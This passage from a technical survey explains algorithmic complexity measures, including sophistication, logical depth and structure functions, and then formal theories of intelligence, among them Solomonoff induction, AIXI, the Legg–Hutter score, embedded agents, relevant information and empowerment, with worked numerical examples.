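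Vereshchagin and Vitányi's main theorem connects the two requirements. Among models of at most α bits, one that gives the shortest two-part code also makes x as typical as any model within that limit can, up to terms logarithmic in the length of x. This is useful because a search can keep finding shorter two-part codes, but no algorithm can approximate the lowest achievable randomness deficiency from above or below. The search leads to the best model within the limit, although nobody can tell when it has finished. The theorem justifies minimum description length only in an ideal setting, where the candidates include every set a program can list and computing time is unlimited. Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe their results as "pristine truths that hold in a platonic world" and offer them as a guide for work with narrower classes of models.

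They also show that a set can serve as a predictor. After reading the first digits of x, the predictor takes the members of S that begin with those digits, and the probability it gives to a 1 is the fraction of them that have a 1 next. The product of the probabilities it gives to the actual digits is 1/|S|, so its total surprisal is log₂ |S|. For the forager's record this is 469,000 bits over a million mornings. A more complex predictor can lower the figure only by memorising parts of the record, which doesn't help it predict the next morning.

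### Sophistication and its slack

In the late 1980s Moshe Koppel gave the name sophistication to the length of the structural part. He expressed structure through computable functions, but Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, give an equivalent definition that uses sets:

soph_c(x) = min { K(S) : S contains x, K(S) + log₂ |S| ≤ K(x) + c }

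The slack c is the number of bits by which the two-part code may be longer than the shortest program. A million zeros, typical coin tosses and the forager's record all have low sophistication. The record's sophistication is about 20 bits plus the length of the fixed instructions. On any reasonable machine, that total is a tiny fraction of the record's complexity of 469,000 bits.

A common objection to sophistication is that a slight change in the slack can change its value enormously. Aaronson and colleagues confirm that it can fall from almost n, the length of the string, to a small constant. This happens because a string x with sophistication close to n must also have complexity K(x) close to n. The set of all n-digit strings then gives a two-part code only slightly longer than K(x), so the set counts as a model once the slack grows by a few bits.

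Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow solved this problem by adding the slack to the sophistication. Their coarse sophistication is the minimum of c + soph_c(x) over all values of the slack c. If 40 bits of slack bring a string's sophistication down to 10, its coarse sophistication is at most 50. For a string x of length n, using the set of all n-bit strings as the model gives a sum of about n − K(x), and using the set that contains only x gives about K(x). The smaller of these is at most n/2, so coarse sophistication cannot be much more than n/2.

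### Which strings have high sophistication

Some strings have high sophistication at almost any slack. Vereshchagin and Shen present a construction that Shen published in 1983. To illustrate it with numbers, take every set that has at most 2^699,000 members and that a program of at most 300,000 bits can list. There are fewer than 2^300,001 of these sets, so together they contain fewer than 2^999,001 strings and can't include all 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits. Let u be the first million-bit string, in alphabetical order, that is in none of the sets.

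The complexity of u is only a little over 300,000 bits. A program for u of about that length contains the program of at most 300,000 bits that takes longest to halt. It runs that program and counts the steps, runs every other program of at most 300,000 bits for the same number of steps, collects the sets they have listed, and outputs the first string missing from all of them. But every model of u of at most 300,000 bits is a set with more than 2^699,000 members, so its two-part code is more than twice as long as K(u). A good model of u therefore has to be practically as complex as u itself, so u's sophistication and coarse sophistication are both about 300,000 bits.

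The construction depends on the rule that a program must halt after listing its set. Without this rule, the set of all strings with complexity at most K(x) would be a simple model for any x, and no string would have high sophistication.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that the structure function can take essentially any shape that its definition allows. Antistochastic strings are at one extreme. Every model simpler than such a string does no better than an arbitrary division of the set of all strings. *Some properties of antistochastic strings* (2014) shows that if an antistochastic string has a million digits and a complexity of 300,000 bits, then any 300,000 of its digits, together with a small amount of extra information, are enough to reconstruct the rest.

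Strings like these almost never arise by chance. Vereshchagin and Shen show that a universal machine fed with coin tosses has a probability of at most 2^(−α + O(log n)) of outputting a string of n digits for which no model of at most α bits gives a randomness deficiency of at most α. The same bound holds for any other randomised algorithm, up to a constant factor that depends on the algorithm. Epstein and Levin (2011), in *Sets Have Simple Members*, explain that these strings contain a large amount of information about which programs halt. They conclude that there is no way to generate them, relying on a version of the Church–Turing thesis, the widely held but unproved assumption that no physical process can do what a Turing machine cannot.

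Vereshchagin and Vitányi suggest that such data may nevertheless be common in practice, for example in a small sample from a complex process. That seems doubtful if simple laws and chance produced the process, because the process and the sample are then together the output of one simple randomised algorithm, and the bound applies to them.

No one can prove that a specific string has high sophistication. Finzi and colleagues derive this from Chaitin's limit on proofs. A string's sophistication exceeds its complexity by at most a constant, so a proof of high sophistication would also prove high complexity, and a formal system cannot prove that a string's complexity is above a certain number of bits. Finzi and colleagues put this limit at no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines. The definition of u does not help, because finding the slowest program would require knowing which programs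 halt.

### Logical depth and unlimited computing time

Charles Bennett proposed measuring structure by time instead of length. The logical depth of x is the running time of the fastest program that outputs x and is at most c bits longer than the shortest one:

depth_c(x) = min { running time of p : U(p) = x, length of p ≤ K(x) + c }

A million zeros and a million coin tosses are both shallow, because in each case a near-shortest program can print the string about as fast as it can write digits. A deep string has a short program that runs for a long time, and no fast program that is nearly as short. Bennett justified the measure by arguing that short programs are the most probable explanations of an object, so depth estimates how much computation went into producing it. Aaronson and colleagues object that intricate patterns need not take long to produce. A short program can produce them quickly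 by running the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules.

Depth and sophistication are closely related. The Busy Beaver function BB(k) is the largest number of steps a k-bit program can run before halting, and it grows faster than any computable function. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues prove in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) that a string with s bits of sophistication has a logical depth of roughly BB(s), with some adjustment of the slack. So if a near-shortest program for an object can finish within the age of the universe, the object's sophistication is very small, however intricate it looks.

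Aaronson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about any short program that uses chance. Suppose such a program simulates cream mixing into coffee, and x is the state of the cup at some step. One model of x is the set of all states that are about as probable as x at that step. This set can be described in a few bits by specifying the program, the step and the probability, and x is almost certainly typical of it. So x has low sophistication even when the cup is full of tendrils of cream. Listing the set could take an enormous amount of computing, but the definition of sophistication doesn't take that into account.

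This objection is more serious than the one about slack, which coarse sophistication resolves. Aaronson and colleagues point out that a limit on computing time would block their argument and make the measure computable. Epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues introduced in 2026, includes such a limit.

### A simulation of mixing fluids

The coffee example was meant to explain why closed systems seem to become more complex and then simpler again while their entropy keeps rising. Coffee with a layer of cream on top is easy to describe, and so is a uniform mixture, but the stages between them are not. Aaronson and colleagues simulated the process on a square grid that began with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In the interacting version, each cell holds one particle, and each step swaps a randomly chosen pair of neighbouring particles of different kinds. In the non-interacting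 version, any number of cream particles can share a cell, and every cream particle moves to a random neighbouring cell at each step.

They estimated the entropy of a state by compressing the grid with gzip and recording the file size. They estimated its complexity by first blurring the grid, replacing each cell with the average of the square around it and rounding the averages to three levels (mostly coffee, mixed, mostly cream), and then compressing the result. This measure, which they call apparent complexity, amounts to sophistication with only one permitted model, the set of all grids that look the same after blurring.

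Estimated entropy rose in both versions, while estimated complexity rose and then fell. Other compression programs gave similar curves. Peak complexity grew in proportion to the grid's width, and the time to reach the peak grew with the square of the width.

But part of this result came from the rounding. Where the blurred grid changes gradually from one level to the next, small random fluctuations push cells across the boundary, and the compressor has to record every change. Aaronson and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with seven levels and changed any cell within one level of its row's most common level to that level. The interacting version still showed a rise and fall, with more noise, but the peak almost disappeared in the non-interacting version.

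They also proved that the non-interacting version never becomes complex by this measure. Each particle moves independently, so the expected amount of cream in a square depends only on its row and the time. If the squares are large enough, the actual amounts are almost certain to stay close to the expected ones, and a program can then calculate the whole corrected picture from the grid's width n and the number of steps t. The program and these two numbers take about log₂ n + log₂ t bits plus a constant. The proof is of limited use for small grids, because with ten shades of grey and a grid 100 cells wide, the squares must be much wider than 54 cells.

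There is no such proof for the interacting version. A compressed file's size is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest description, so the blurred grid at the peak could have a much shorter description than the one gzip produced. The correction also assumes that cells in the same row should look alike, which suits a cup that starts in horizontal layers.

Another objection is that the choice of blurring reflects human eyesight. Aaronson and colleagues reply that averaging over neighbouring cells is natural because particles interact only with their neighbours. They also tried an algorithm that searches for a two-part code without blurring, but its estimates were noisy and showed no clear trend. Shalizi and two co-authors proposed another measure that avoids blurring, the mutual information between the events that could have influenced a cell and the events that it could influence.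 But this measure can give a high value to a fully mixed cup in which only one particle moves at a time, because each step leaves the random arrangement almost unchanged.

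## Intelligence defined through complexity (1964–2026)

The minimum description length principle picks a single model of the data. Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, published in 1964, instead keeps every model that a computer can run and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Marcus Hutter based a theory of ideal agents on this method in 2000, and in 2007 he and Shane Legg used that theory to define intelligence as a number.

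### Solomonoff's universal prior

Solomonoff's hypotheses are computable rules that give a probability to every string of symbols. The universal prior gives a hypothesis ν the weight 2^−K(ν), so each extra bit of program length halves the weight. The prediction is the weighted sum over all hypotheses:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^−K(ν) ν(x)

Here ν(x) is the probability of the string x under ν. Once x has appeared, the probability that the next symbol is 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x).

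Suppose that "fair coin" has a complexity of 8 bits and "always 0" a complexity of 12. "Fair coin" then starts with 16 times the weight of "always 0". Each 0 halves the probability of the data under "fair coin" and leaves it unchanged under "always 0". The two hypotheses have equal weight after four zeros, and after 14 zeros "always 0" has 1,024 times the weight of "fair coin".

Fourteen years later Solomonoff proved a limit on the method's errors. Let μ be the true source. The sum ξ includes μ with weight 2^−K(μ), so ξ(x) is at least 2^−K(μ) μ(x) for every string x. Taking logarithms, the surprisal of x under ξ exceeds its surprisal under μ by at most K(μ) bits, however long x is. The squared error at one step is the sum, over all possible symbols, of the squared difference between the two predicted probabilities. Its expected value is at most ln 2 (about 0.69) times the expected extra surprisal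 at that step. Adding up all the steps gives

total expected squared error ≤ K(μ) ln 2

For a source with a complexity of 100 bits, the total over an infinite sequence is at most 69, so the errors must shrink towards zero. If the source involves no chance, *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives the same limit for the total probability that the method assigns to wrong symbols. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter (2001) regards Solomonoff's bound as the main justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity. By the invariance theorem, changing the reference machine raises the bound by at most a constant.

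No program can carry out the method exactly, because K is incomputable. A neural network that learns to predict sequences from many sources can at best approximate the method. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) calculates how much error the approximation can add. If the approximate predictor's total surprisal exceeds that of ξ by η bits, averaged over sources according to the prior, then the extra squared error, averaged in the same way, is at most proportional to η. For an individual source μ, however, the extra error can be proportional to η × 2^K(μ).

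Their proof uses an opening string that is rare under ξ but certain under μ, and replaces the predictions that follow it with coin tosses. If the opening has a probability of one in a million under ξ, replacing the next 1,000 predictions adds at most 0.001 bits of loss on average. But when the source is μ, all 1,000 predictions are useless. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why trained models can do well on benchmarks overall but badly in rare situations.

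### From prediction to AIXI

Hutter's agent, AIXI, extends Solomonoff's method from predicting a sequence, which the predictor does not affect, to choosing actions that change what the agent observes next. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) sets out the construction in four steps.

The hypotheses are now environments. Each percept e that the agent receives consists of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1.

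Next, the universal prior combines all computable environments into one:

ξ(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t) = Σ 2^−K(ν) ν(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t)

The double bar means that the actions are given and only the percepts have probabilities. As percepts arrive, environments that made them improbable lose weight, as "fair coin" did after a run of zeros.

The third step defines success as the value V(π,ν) of a policy π in an environment ν, which is the expected sum of the policy's rewards. Later rewards count for less according to a fixed discount, and the sum is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

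Finally, AIXI is the policy with the highest value in ξ. With two steps left and no discount, its next action is the a₁ that achieves the maximum in

max over a₁ of Σ_e₁ max over a₂ of Σ_e₂ (r₁ + r₂) ξ(e₁e₂ ‖ a₁a₂)

The agent averages over its possible percepts and assumes that it will choose its next action equally well. The forager has two actions and four possible percepts (food or no food, and a cue to the left or right), which makes eight branches per morning and about a billion over ten mornings. Each branch also requires a sum over infinitely many environments. AIXI is incomputable, and its proponents offer it as a standard for comparison.

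### The Legg–Hutter score

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, begin with an informal definition, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π,μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. That restriction removes the need for a discount, because the environment itself determines how much early and late rewards are worth.

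The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests already rely on it. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10 under the rule 2k, and with 58 under the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, but only 10 is marked correct. They also describe a game in which a player is offered twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and keeps each one by saying "yes", but is shot for saying "yes" to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who says "no" at that point survives by luck. The player who says "yes" still gets a higher score overall, because the version of the game without the shooting has a shorter program and so a higher weight.

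An environment can be complex without being difficult. A complex environment that always gives the full reward is easy for every policy, yet its weight in Legg and Hutter's measure is small. They accept this because an agent has to guess which environment it is in before it knows what will earn reward.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, gets a very low score because it earns reward in only one fairly complex environment. A simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, and one that also remembers its previous actions does better still. AIXI gets the highest score. Legg and Hutter derived the score from the equations for AIXI, and Υ(π) is the value of π in the mixture ξ, so its high score is not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent.

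The score, like Kolmogorov complexity, is incomputable, so any practical test has to approximate it. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe the score as computable only in the limit.

### Swapping two complexities

Three environments show how much the score depends on the reference machine. The forager's food is always on the left in the first environment and always on the right in the other two. The third also has a lamp that flashes in a fixed pattern unrelated to the food. Policy A always goes left and policy B always goes right. Finding food every morning earns a total reward of 1. The complexities in the table are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

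| | Complexity and weight on machine U | Complexity and weight on machine V |
|---|---|---|
| Food on the left | 3 bits: 0.125 | 5 bits: 0.031 |
| Food on the right | 5 bits: 0.031 | 3 bits: 0.125 |
| Food on the right, with lamp | 10 bits: 0.001 | 10 bits: 0.001 |
| Score of policy A | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Score of policy B | 0.032 | 0.126 |

Machines U and V differ only in which side has the shorter name, but policy A is about four times as intelligent as policy B on U and less intelligent than B on V.

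The invariance theorem helps little here, because an additive constant in K becomes a multiplicative one in the score. A difference of two bits changes a weight by a factor of four, and the differences of hundreds of bits that Kolmogorov expected between reasonable machines could change it by a factor of more than 10¹⁰⁰.

Learning reduces the problem. Policy C goes left on the first morning and afterwards goes wherever the food must be. Over 1,000 equally weighted mornings, it loses at most one meal and scores 0.157 on either machine. The choice of machine hardly affects the score of an agent that can find out where it is without losing much. But if a wrong first trip is fatal, policy C has no chance to learn, and its scores fall to those of policy A.

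### Priors that an agent never unlearns

Leike and Hutter prove that for AIXI the problem can be as bad as in the fatal case. Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, starts with any computable policy, such as always going left. It gives about half the weight to an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent deviates from it. The ordinary mixture keeps a weight of ε/2, where ε is small.

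Let ε be 0.01. As long as the forager goes left, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so no observation can favour one over the other. The probability of the punishing environment stays at 1/1.01, or about 99%. Going right therefore has an expected value of at most 0.0099, while the forager finds food on half of all mornings by going left. It goes left for the rest of its life, although it would find food on 90% of mornings if it followed its cue. It would break the rule only if it expected to earn less than 0.01 by going left.

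Solomonoff's bound does not prevent this. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, and the dogmatic forager correctly expects food half the time, but it never gets evidence about the actions it avoids. A poor prior can therefore make an agent miss most of the reward it could have earned, even though it would cause a predictor to make only a limited number of errors.

Leike and Hutter show that AIXI with an unsuitable prior can come arbitrarily close to the lowest score that any policy gets on a standard machine. They also show that any computable policy, including "do nothing", can be brought arbitrarily close to the highest score by choosing a suitable reference machine. In one example, they construct a machine that gives 99.9% of the weight to a single environment, where the first action leads to either full reward or zero reward forever. Every policy then scores above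 0.999 or below 0.001.

Another proposed standard is Pareto optimality, which a policy meets if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Every policy meets this standard, because for any two policies that differ, some environment rewards the choices of the first and punishes those of the second. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and that none of its remaining optimality results is both non-trivial and independent of the choice of machine.

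### Natural machines and longer exploration

Dismissing these machines as contrived requires a way to identify natural ones. Markus Müller tried to do this in 2010 by supposing that machines imitate one another at random, with shorter translation programs more likely, and asking which machines would come up most often in the long run. The calculation has no stable answer. Another proposal accepts only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, with short programs. Someone still has to choose the standard machine, and Leike and Hutter's figures suggest that the proposal would not exclude the dogmatic machine. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run programs for the standard one. For the standard machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the translation program has to describe the standard machine, the policy and ε. This description is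 short if the policy is as simple as "always go left".

A better reply is to restrict the environments considered. A Bayesian agent's value approaches the best possible if the agent can recover from every mistake and gives enough weight to the distant future. This holds in ergodic Markov decision processes, where the current state contains everything relevant to the future and every state remains reachable. AIXI also succeeds at predicting sequences if it maximizes only the next reward, because threats about later rewards then don't affect its choices. These results cover many laboratory tasks but not the irreversible choices that make the prior matter.

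A third reply changes the agent by making it explore more. The standard for such agents is asymptotic optimality, which requires the gap between the agent's value and the best value available from its current position to shrink to zero. Weak asymptotic optimality requires this only of the average gap. The agent BayesExp achieves the weak version on any reference machine, but AIXI does not. No deterministic agent can achieve the strong version, but *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) presents a randomised agent, Inq, that does. Inq explores by making expeditions that maximise its expected information gain about the environment.

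Asymptotic optimality avoids dependence on the prior, but Catt also shows that every asymptotically optimal agent eventually becomes incapacitated, because it has to keep trying options that look disastrous. Falling into an inescapable trap helps it meet the standard, because every policy is equally bad there and the gap to the best policy is zero. Catt's alternative, Mentee, explores only by copying a human mentor, who supplies the knowledge about danger that the prior did not. It learns to outperform the mentor and asks for help less often over time. In small grid worlds with traps, it beat the asymptotically optimal agents.

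Asymptotic optimality is also a poor substitute for what Legg and Hutter wanted to measure. They argued that an agent may eventually succeed without much intelligence by trying a vast number of solutions, and that intelligence lies in adapting quickly. Any measure of how quickly an agent adapts depends on what the agent assumes before it has much evidence, so the choice of prior is unavoidable.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for the prior's weights. The objection seems right for agents that choose actions. Solomonoff's bound shows that a preference for short programs works for prediction whichever universal machine is used to measure their length, but Leike and Hutter show that nothing similar holds for AIXI.

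### Whose goal the score measures

Legg and Hutter needed a way to tell an agent its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to a single goal, and explaining it would require language. They therefore made the reward part of what the agent perceives, much as a trainer rewards an animal with treats. They granted that an agent might be intelligent without an objective, but thought that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

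The score consequently mixes ability with willingness to pursue the reward. An agent that minimises reward as well as AIXI maximises it gets the lowest possible score, even though both agents need the same abilities, because replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns one task into the other. An animal that wants to go where its cue points will also score badly wherever the cue misleads, however skilfully it follows the cue. A high score is therefore evidence of ability, but an agent may score low only because it has another goal.

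Catt shows that a Bayesian agent can learn as well from a one-bit reward as from a finer-grained one. The form of the signal therefore matters less, but someone outside the agent still has to decide when to send it.

### Agents inside the world they model

AIXI sends actions to its environment and receives percepts from it, but its own workings are not part of that environment. A real agent runs on hardware that the world can damage, and other agents can predict what it will do. AIXI cannot represent itself correctly, because it is incomputable and all its hypotheses are computable. If its environment contains another AIXI, the true environment may not be among its hypotheses, and Solomonoff's bound then does not apply.

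Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, turn the usual informal complaints about AIXI into theorems. They focus on a variant of AIXI that applies the universal prior to actions and percepts together, and prove that failures occur within the theory. *AIXI Agent foundations*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, defends this approach more broadly. It proposes the theory of AIXI as the central framework for agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, including agents that are part of their world, because the theory can be used to state AIXI's supposed limitations precisely. According to the series, many of these limitations can probably be repaired or will not arise in practice.

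*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) offers a substantial repair by making the agent's hypotheses whole universes that contain the agent, so it predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. For the predictions to converge, the true universe must be among the hypotheses, a condition known as a grain of truth. The paper meets this condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that gives probabilities for the output of programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Agents of this kind can predict one another consistently without an endless regress of predictions about each other's predictions.

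The change affects what counts as a good decision. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. If the agent treats its copy's choice as independent of its own, defecting earns more whatever the copy does. The embedded agent models both choices jointly. In that model, its own cooperation is evidence that the copy cooperates, so it compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection and cooperates.

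The universal prior gives more weight to models in which agents run similar programs, because these models have shorter descriptions. If two agents run the same 10,000-bit program, a description of their universe needs to include it only once, so the description is about 10,000 bits shorter than it would be if the agents ran two unrelated programs of that length. Meulemans and colleagues measure the similarity between agents by algorithmic mutual information, which is the number of bits saved by compressing their programs together instead of separately.

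This answers the objection that the theory of AIXI cannot represent an agent as part of its world, and is the best argument so far for using the theory in agent foundations. The older problem of the prior remains. The weights of universes also depend on a reference machine, and Meulemans and colleagues prove only that agents approach a state in which each responds well to its own beliefs. Those beliefs may be wrong about actions that nobody takes, as the dogmatic forager's are. The repaired agents also need an oracle that no computer can provide, while real embedded agents have less computing power than their surroundings.

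### An agent smaller than its environment

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts from that limit. The environment is a universal computer in which every part changes by the same local rule, as in the Game of Life. The agent is a finite pattern inside it, with some cells for inputs, some for outputs and some for its internal state. Because the agent's state is finite, there are always sequences of behaviour it cannot produce.

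They replace reward with a quantity they call interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

An agent's interactivity is high if its future behaviour is complex on its own but easy to describe given its past behaviour. Behaviour here means the sequence of the agent's inputs and outputs. The environment serves as the reference machine, so the theorist doesn't choose one within a given world. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity and that more capacity allows more interactivity.

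The formula does not quite measure adaptation. An agent could store a million coin tosses and output them over and over. Its next million digits would have a complexity of about a million bits on their own but almost none given the past, so its interactivity would stay near a million bits even though it had learned nothing.

The computable version avoids this case. It replaces both complexities with the errors of the agent's predictor, then takes the errors of a copy that has stopped learning and subtracts the errors of the predictor that keeps learning. Once the predictor has fully learned the loop, both make the same errors and the difference is zero. An agent that maximises this version has to keep finding behaviour that it can still learn to predict.

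Lewandowski and colleagues tested interactivity on agents that observed only their own actions. Policies made of deep linear networks, which have no non-linear steps between layers, sustained their interactivity by producing a slowly changing wave. Adding layers raised their interactivity considerably. The interactivity of standard non-linear networks collapsed, and their actions had no predictable structure. The result is useful for comparing learning algorithms, but the wave achieves nothing outside the agent. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate, but did not test, that an agent with high interactivity could also learn any less demanding behaviour, including the pursuit of rewards.

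### A definition without goals

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, removes rewards, goals and environments altogether. The intelligence density of a system S is

I(S) = log₂ N(S) / C(S)

where C(S) is the length of the system's full description and N(S) is the number of independent outputs it can give to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if having one hardly shortens the shortest program for the other. A system "knows" a subject if N grows without limit as the problems get larger while C stays fixed.

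For example, a table of all products up to 100 × 100 takes about 70,000 bits and has 10,000 entries, so its density is about 0.0002 by the formula. The school method of multiplication takes about 800 bits and handles numbers of any length. For two n-digit numbers, its density is about 6.6n/800, which grows without limit as n increases. The definition separates a general method from a list of memorised answers. A different reference machine changes the density but not whether it grows, so this part of Choi's proposal avoids the reversals that affect the Legg–Hutter score.

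However, the definition ignores whether the outputs are correct, so a program that multiplies wrongly can have the same density as one that multiplies correctly. Choi accepts this, treating correctness as a separate matter that depends on the subject, and concedes that a source of true randomness also passes the test. A program that merely repeats its input takes 14 characters in Python, or 112 bits, and gives a different output for every input. On inputs of 2n digits, its density is about 6.6n/112, seven times that of the multiplication method.

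Choi regards the Legg–Hutter score as complementary to density, because the score concerns the ability to find a suitable method for each new environment, whereas density describes a fixed method. But density cannot replace the score for an agent that has to act. The policies "follow the cue" and "go against the cue" have the same two outputs and descriptions of nearly the same length, so their densities are almost equal, although an agent finds food on 90% of mornings with one and on 10% with the other.

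## Information an agent can use: relevance, control and survival (1990–2023)

To distinguish an animal that follows its cue from one that goes against it, a measure has to include what happens to the animal. Three measures do so within Shannon's theory. Relevant information is the minimum information an agent must take in about the world to reach a given level of utility. Empowerment is the maximum information an agent's actions can carry into its later observations. Semantic information is the part of a system's information about its environment that the system needs in order to persist.

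### The least information that a goal requires

The idea behind relevant information is that facts about the world matter to an agent only if they can guide its actions. Let S be the state of the world and A the agent's action. The agent's policy determines the mutual information I(S;A), which is the number of bits that its actions carry about the state. Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues (2006), in *Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies*, developing a definition from 2001, look for the policy that keeps this number as low as possible without letting the expected utility fall below a chosen level u:

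relevant information = min { I(S;A) : expected utility ≥ u }

If one action is best in every state, the agent can always take it, and the relevant information is zero. If every state has its own best action and u is the highest possible utility, the agent has to identify the state exactly, which takes H(S) bits.

The minimum matters because an agent can use information without doing any better for it. Suppose there are two equally likely states, action 1 is best in state 1, and both actions are equally good in state 2. An agent that takes action 1 in state 1 and tosses a coin in state 2 has to know which state it is in, and its actions carry 0.31 bits of information about the state. An agent that always takes action 1 does just as well without any information about the state.

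Polani and colleagues allow u to be below the maximum because the last small gain in utility can require a lot of information. If a quiz show hides a prize of 100,000 behind one of two doors and nothing behind the other, choosing the right door takes 1 bit. If the other door hides 99,999 instead, the best choice still takes 1 bit, but a contestant who guesses loses only half a unit on average. Lowering u from the maximum by that half unit reduces the relevant information to zero.

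For the forager, let S be the side with the food. Finding food every morning requires at least 1 bit of information about S, finding it on 90% of mornings requires at least 0.531 bits, and finding it on 80% requires at least 0.278. The figure for 90% equals the mutual information between food and cue, so an animal that follows the cue uses all the information the cue carries about the food.

With the alternative cue, which is never wrong but often absent, the forager also receives 0.531 bits but finds food on only 77% of mornings, a success rate that requires just 0.21 bits. The other 0.32 bits distinguish the mornings when the animal knows where the food is from those when it is guessing, which is valuable only to an animal that can stay at home.

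The amount of relevant information differs from the value of information, which Ronald Howard defined in 1966 as the utility an agent gains by having it. The forager's cue provides 0.531 bits of relevant information, and its value is 0.4 meals a morning because it raises the chance of food from 50% to 90%.

Polani and colleagues applied their measure to a colony of cells that can reproduce once it has 100 members. At each step the colony stakes some of its cells on growth. The staked cells double in number with a probability of 0.4 and otherwise die, while a fixed fraction of the remaining cells is lost. The state is the size of the colony, the action is the number of cells staked, and the utility is the probability of ever reaching 100. When the unstaked cells halve at every step, the results are as follows:

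| Information about the colony's size | Probability of reproducing, averaged over starting sizes |
|---|---|
| 4.84 bits | 0.28 |
| 1.73 bits | 0.27 |
| Almost none | 0.20 |

Accepting a success rate one percentage point lower reduces the information needed by almost two thirds. This supports the idea that simple organisms can manage with crude rules, but it comes from one invented problem. In a different problem, the same reduction in information could lower success much more. The calculation also leaves out the resources needed to obtain the information. Polani and colleagues have no proof that their algorithm always settles on a single answer, though it did in every case they tried.

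I(S;A) measures the information used in a single decision. In a long task, an agent can sometimes choose a route now that needs less information later. *Look-Ahead Relevant Information* (van Dijk and Polani, 2011) extended the measure to study such choices. *A space of goals* (2021) treats relevant information as the single-decision case of a broader quantity called information-to-go.

All of these calculations need a utility function supplied from outside. An animal that wanted to go hungry on 90% of mornings would need the same 0.531 bits, so the measure gives no reason to prefer one aim over the other. This is not a problem for a machine with a stated task, but for an animal, the measure gives the information needed for whatever goal a scientist attributes to it, and the scientist may be wrong about the goal.

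### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, at the University of Hertfordshire, looked for a utility function that would suit any agent in any environment. They noticed that many creatures seek positions from which they could do many things. Chimpanzees compete for status, people for money, and good players of the board game Othello for mobility, the number of moves open to them. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, express this as a channel capacity. The agent is the sender, its next n actions are the message, and its own observation after those n actions is what arrives:

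empowerment = max over p(a₁…aₙ) of I(A₁…Aₙ ; Oₙ)

An agent that can perform a hundred different actions has zero empowerment if it observes the same result whichever one it performs. It has one bit of empowerment if it can reliably bring about either of two results that it can tell apart.

Empowerment is a maximum over all ways of choosing the actions, so it describes what the agent could do from its present position. An empowerment-driven agent estimates the empowerment of the positions it could reach and moves towards the one where it is highest. The survey *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that such an agent does not choose its actions from the distribution that achieves the capacity.

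Klyubin and colleagues' simplest example is an agent on an infinite square grid. It can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put, and it observes its own position. Its moves are deterministic, so each cell it can reach is a distinguishable result, and its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable cells. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. In a corridor one cell wide, walls block two of the four moves, so the agent can reach only 2n + 1 cells. At the closed end, it can reach n + 1.

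| Position | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 5 cells: 2.32 bits | 13 cells: 3.70 bits | 61 cells: 5.93 bits |
| Corridor | 3 cells: 1.58 bits | 5 cells: 2.32 bits | 11 cells: 3.46 bits |
| Dead end | 2 cells: 1 bit | 3 cells: 1.58 bits | 6 cells: 2.58 bits |

Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment in a maze of 100 cells. Over one or two steps, the values ranged from those of a dead end to those of an open grid. Over ten steps, empowerment was generally higher in cells with a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze. An agent that seeks empowerment would therefore tend to leave dead ends for well-connected places, even without being given a destination.

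Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the open grid. A box that the agent cannot move blocks some paths and lowers five-step empowerment nearby, from 5.93 bits to as little as 5.86. A box that it can push raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent now controls the box's final position as well as its own. If the agent can push the box but cannot perceive it, empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent moves the box just as far. They intended this, because they wanted a measure that an agent could calculate from its own actions and observations.

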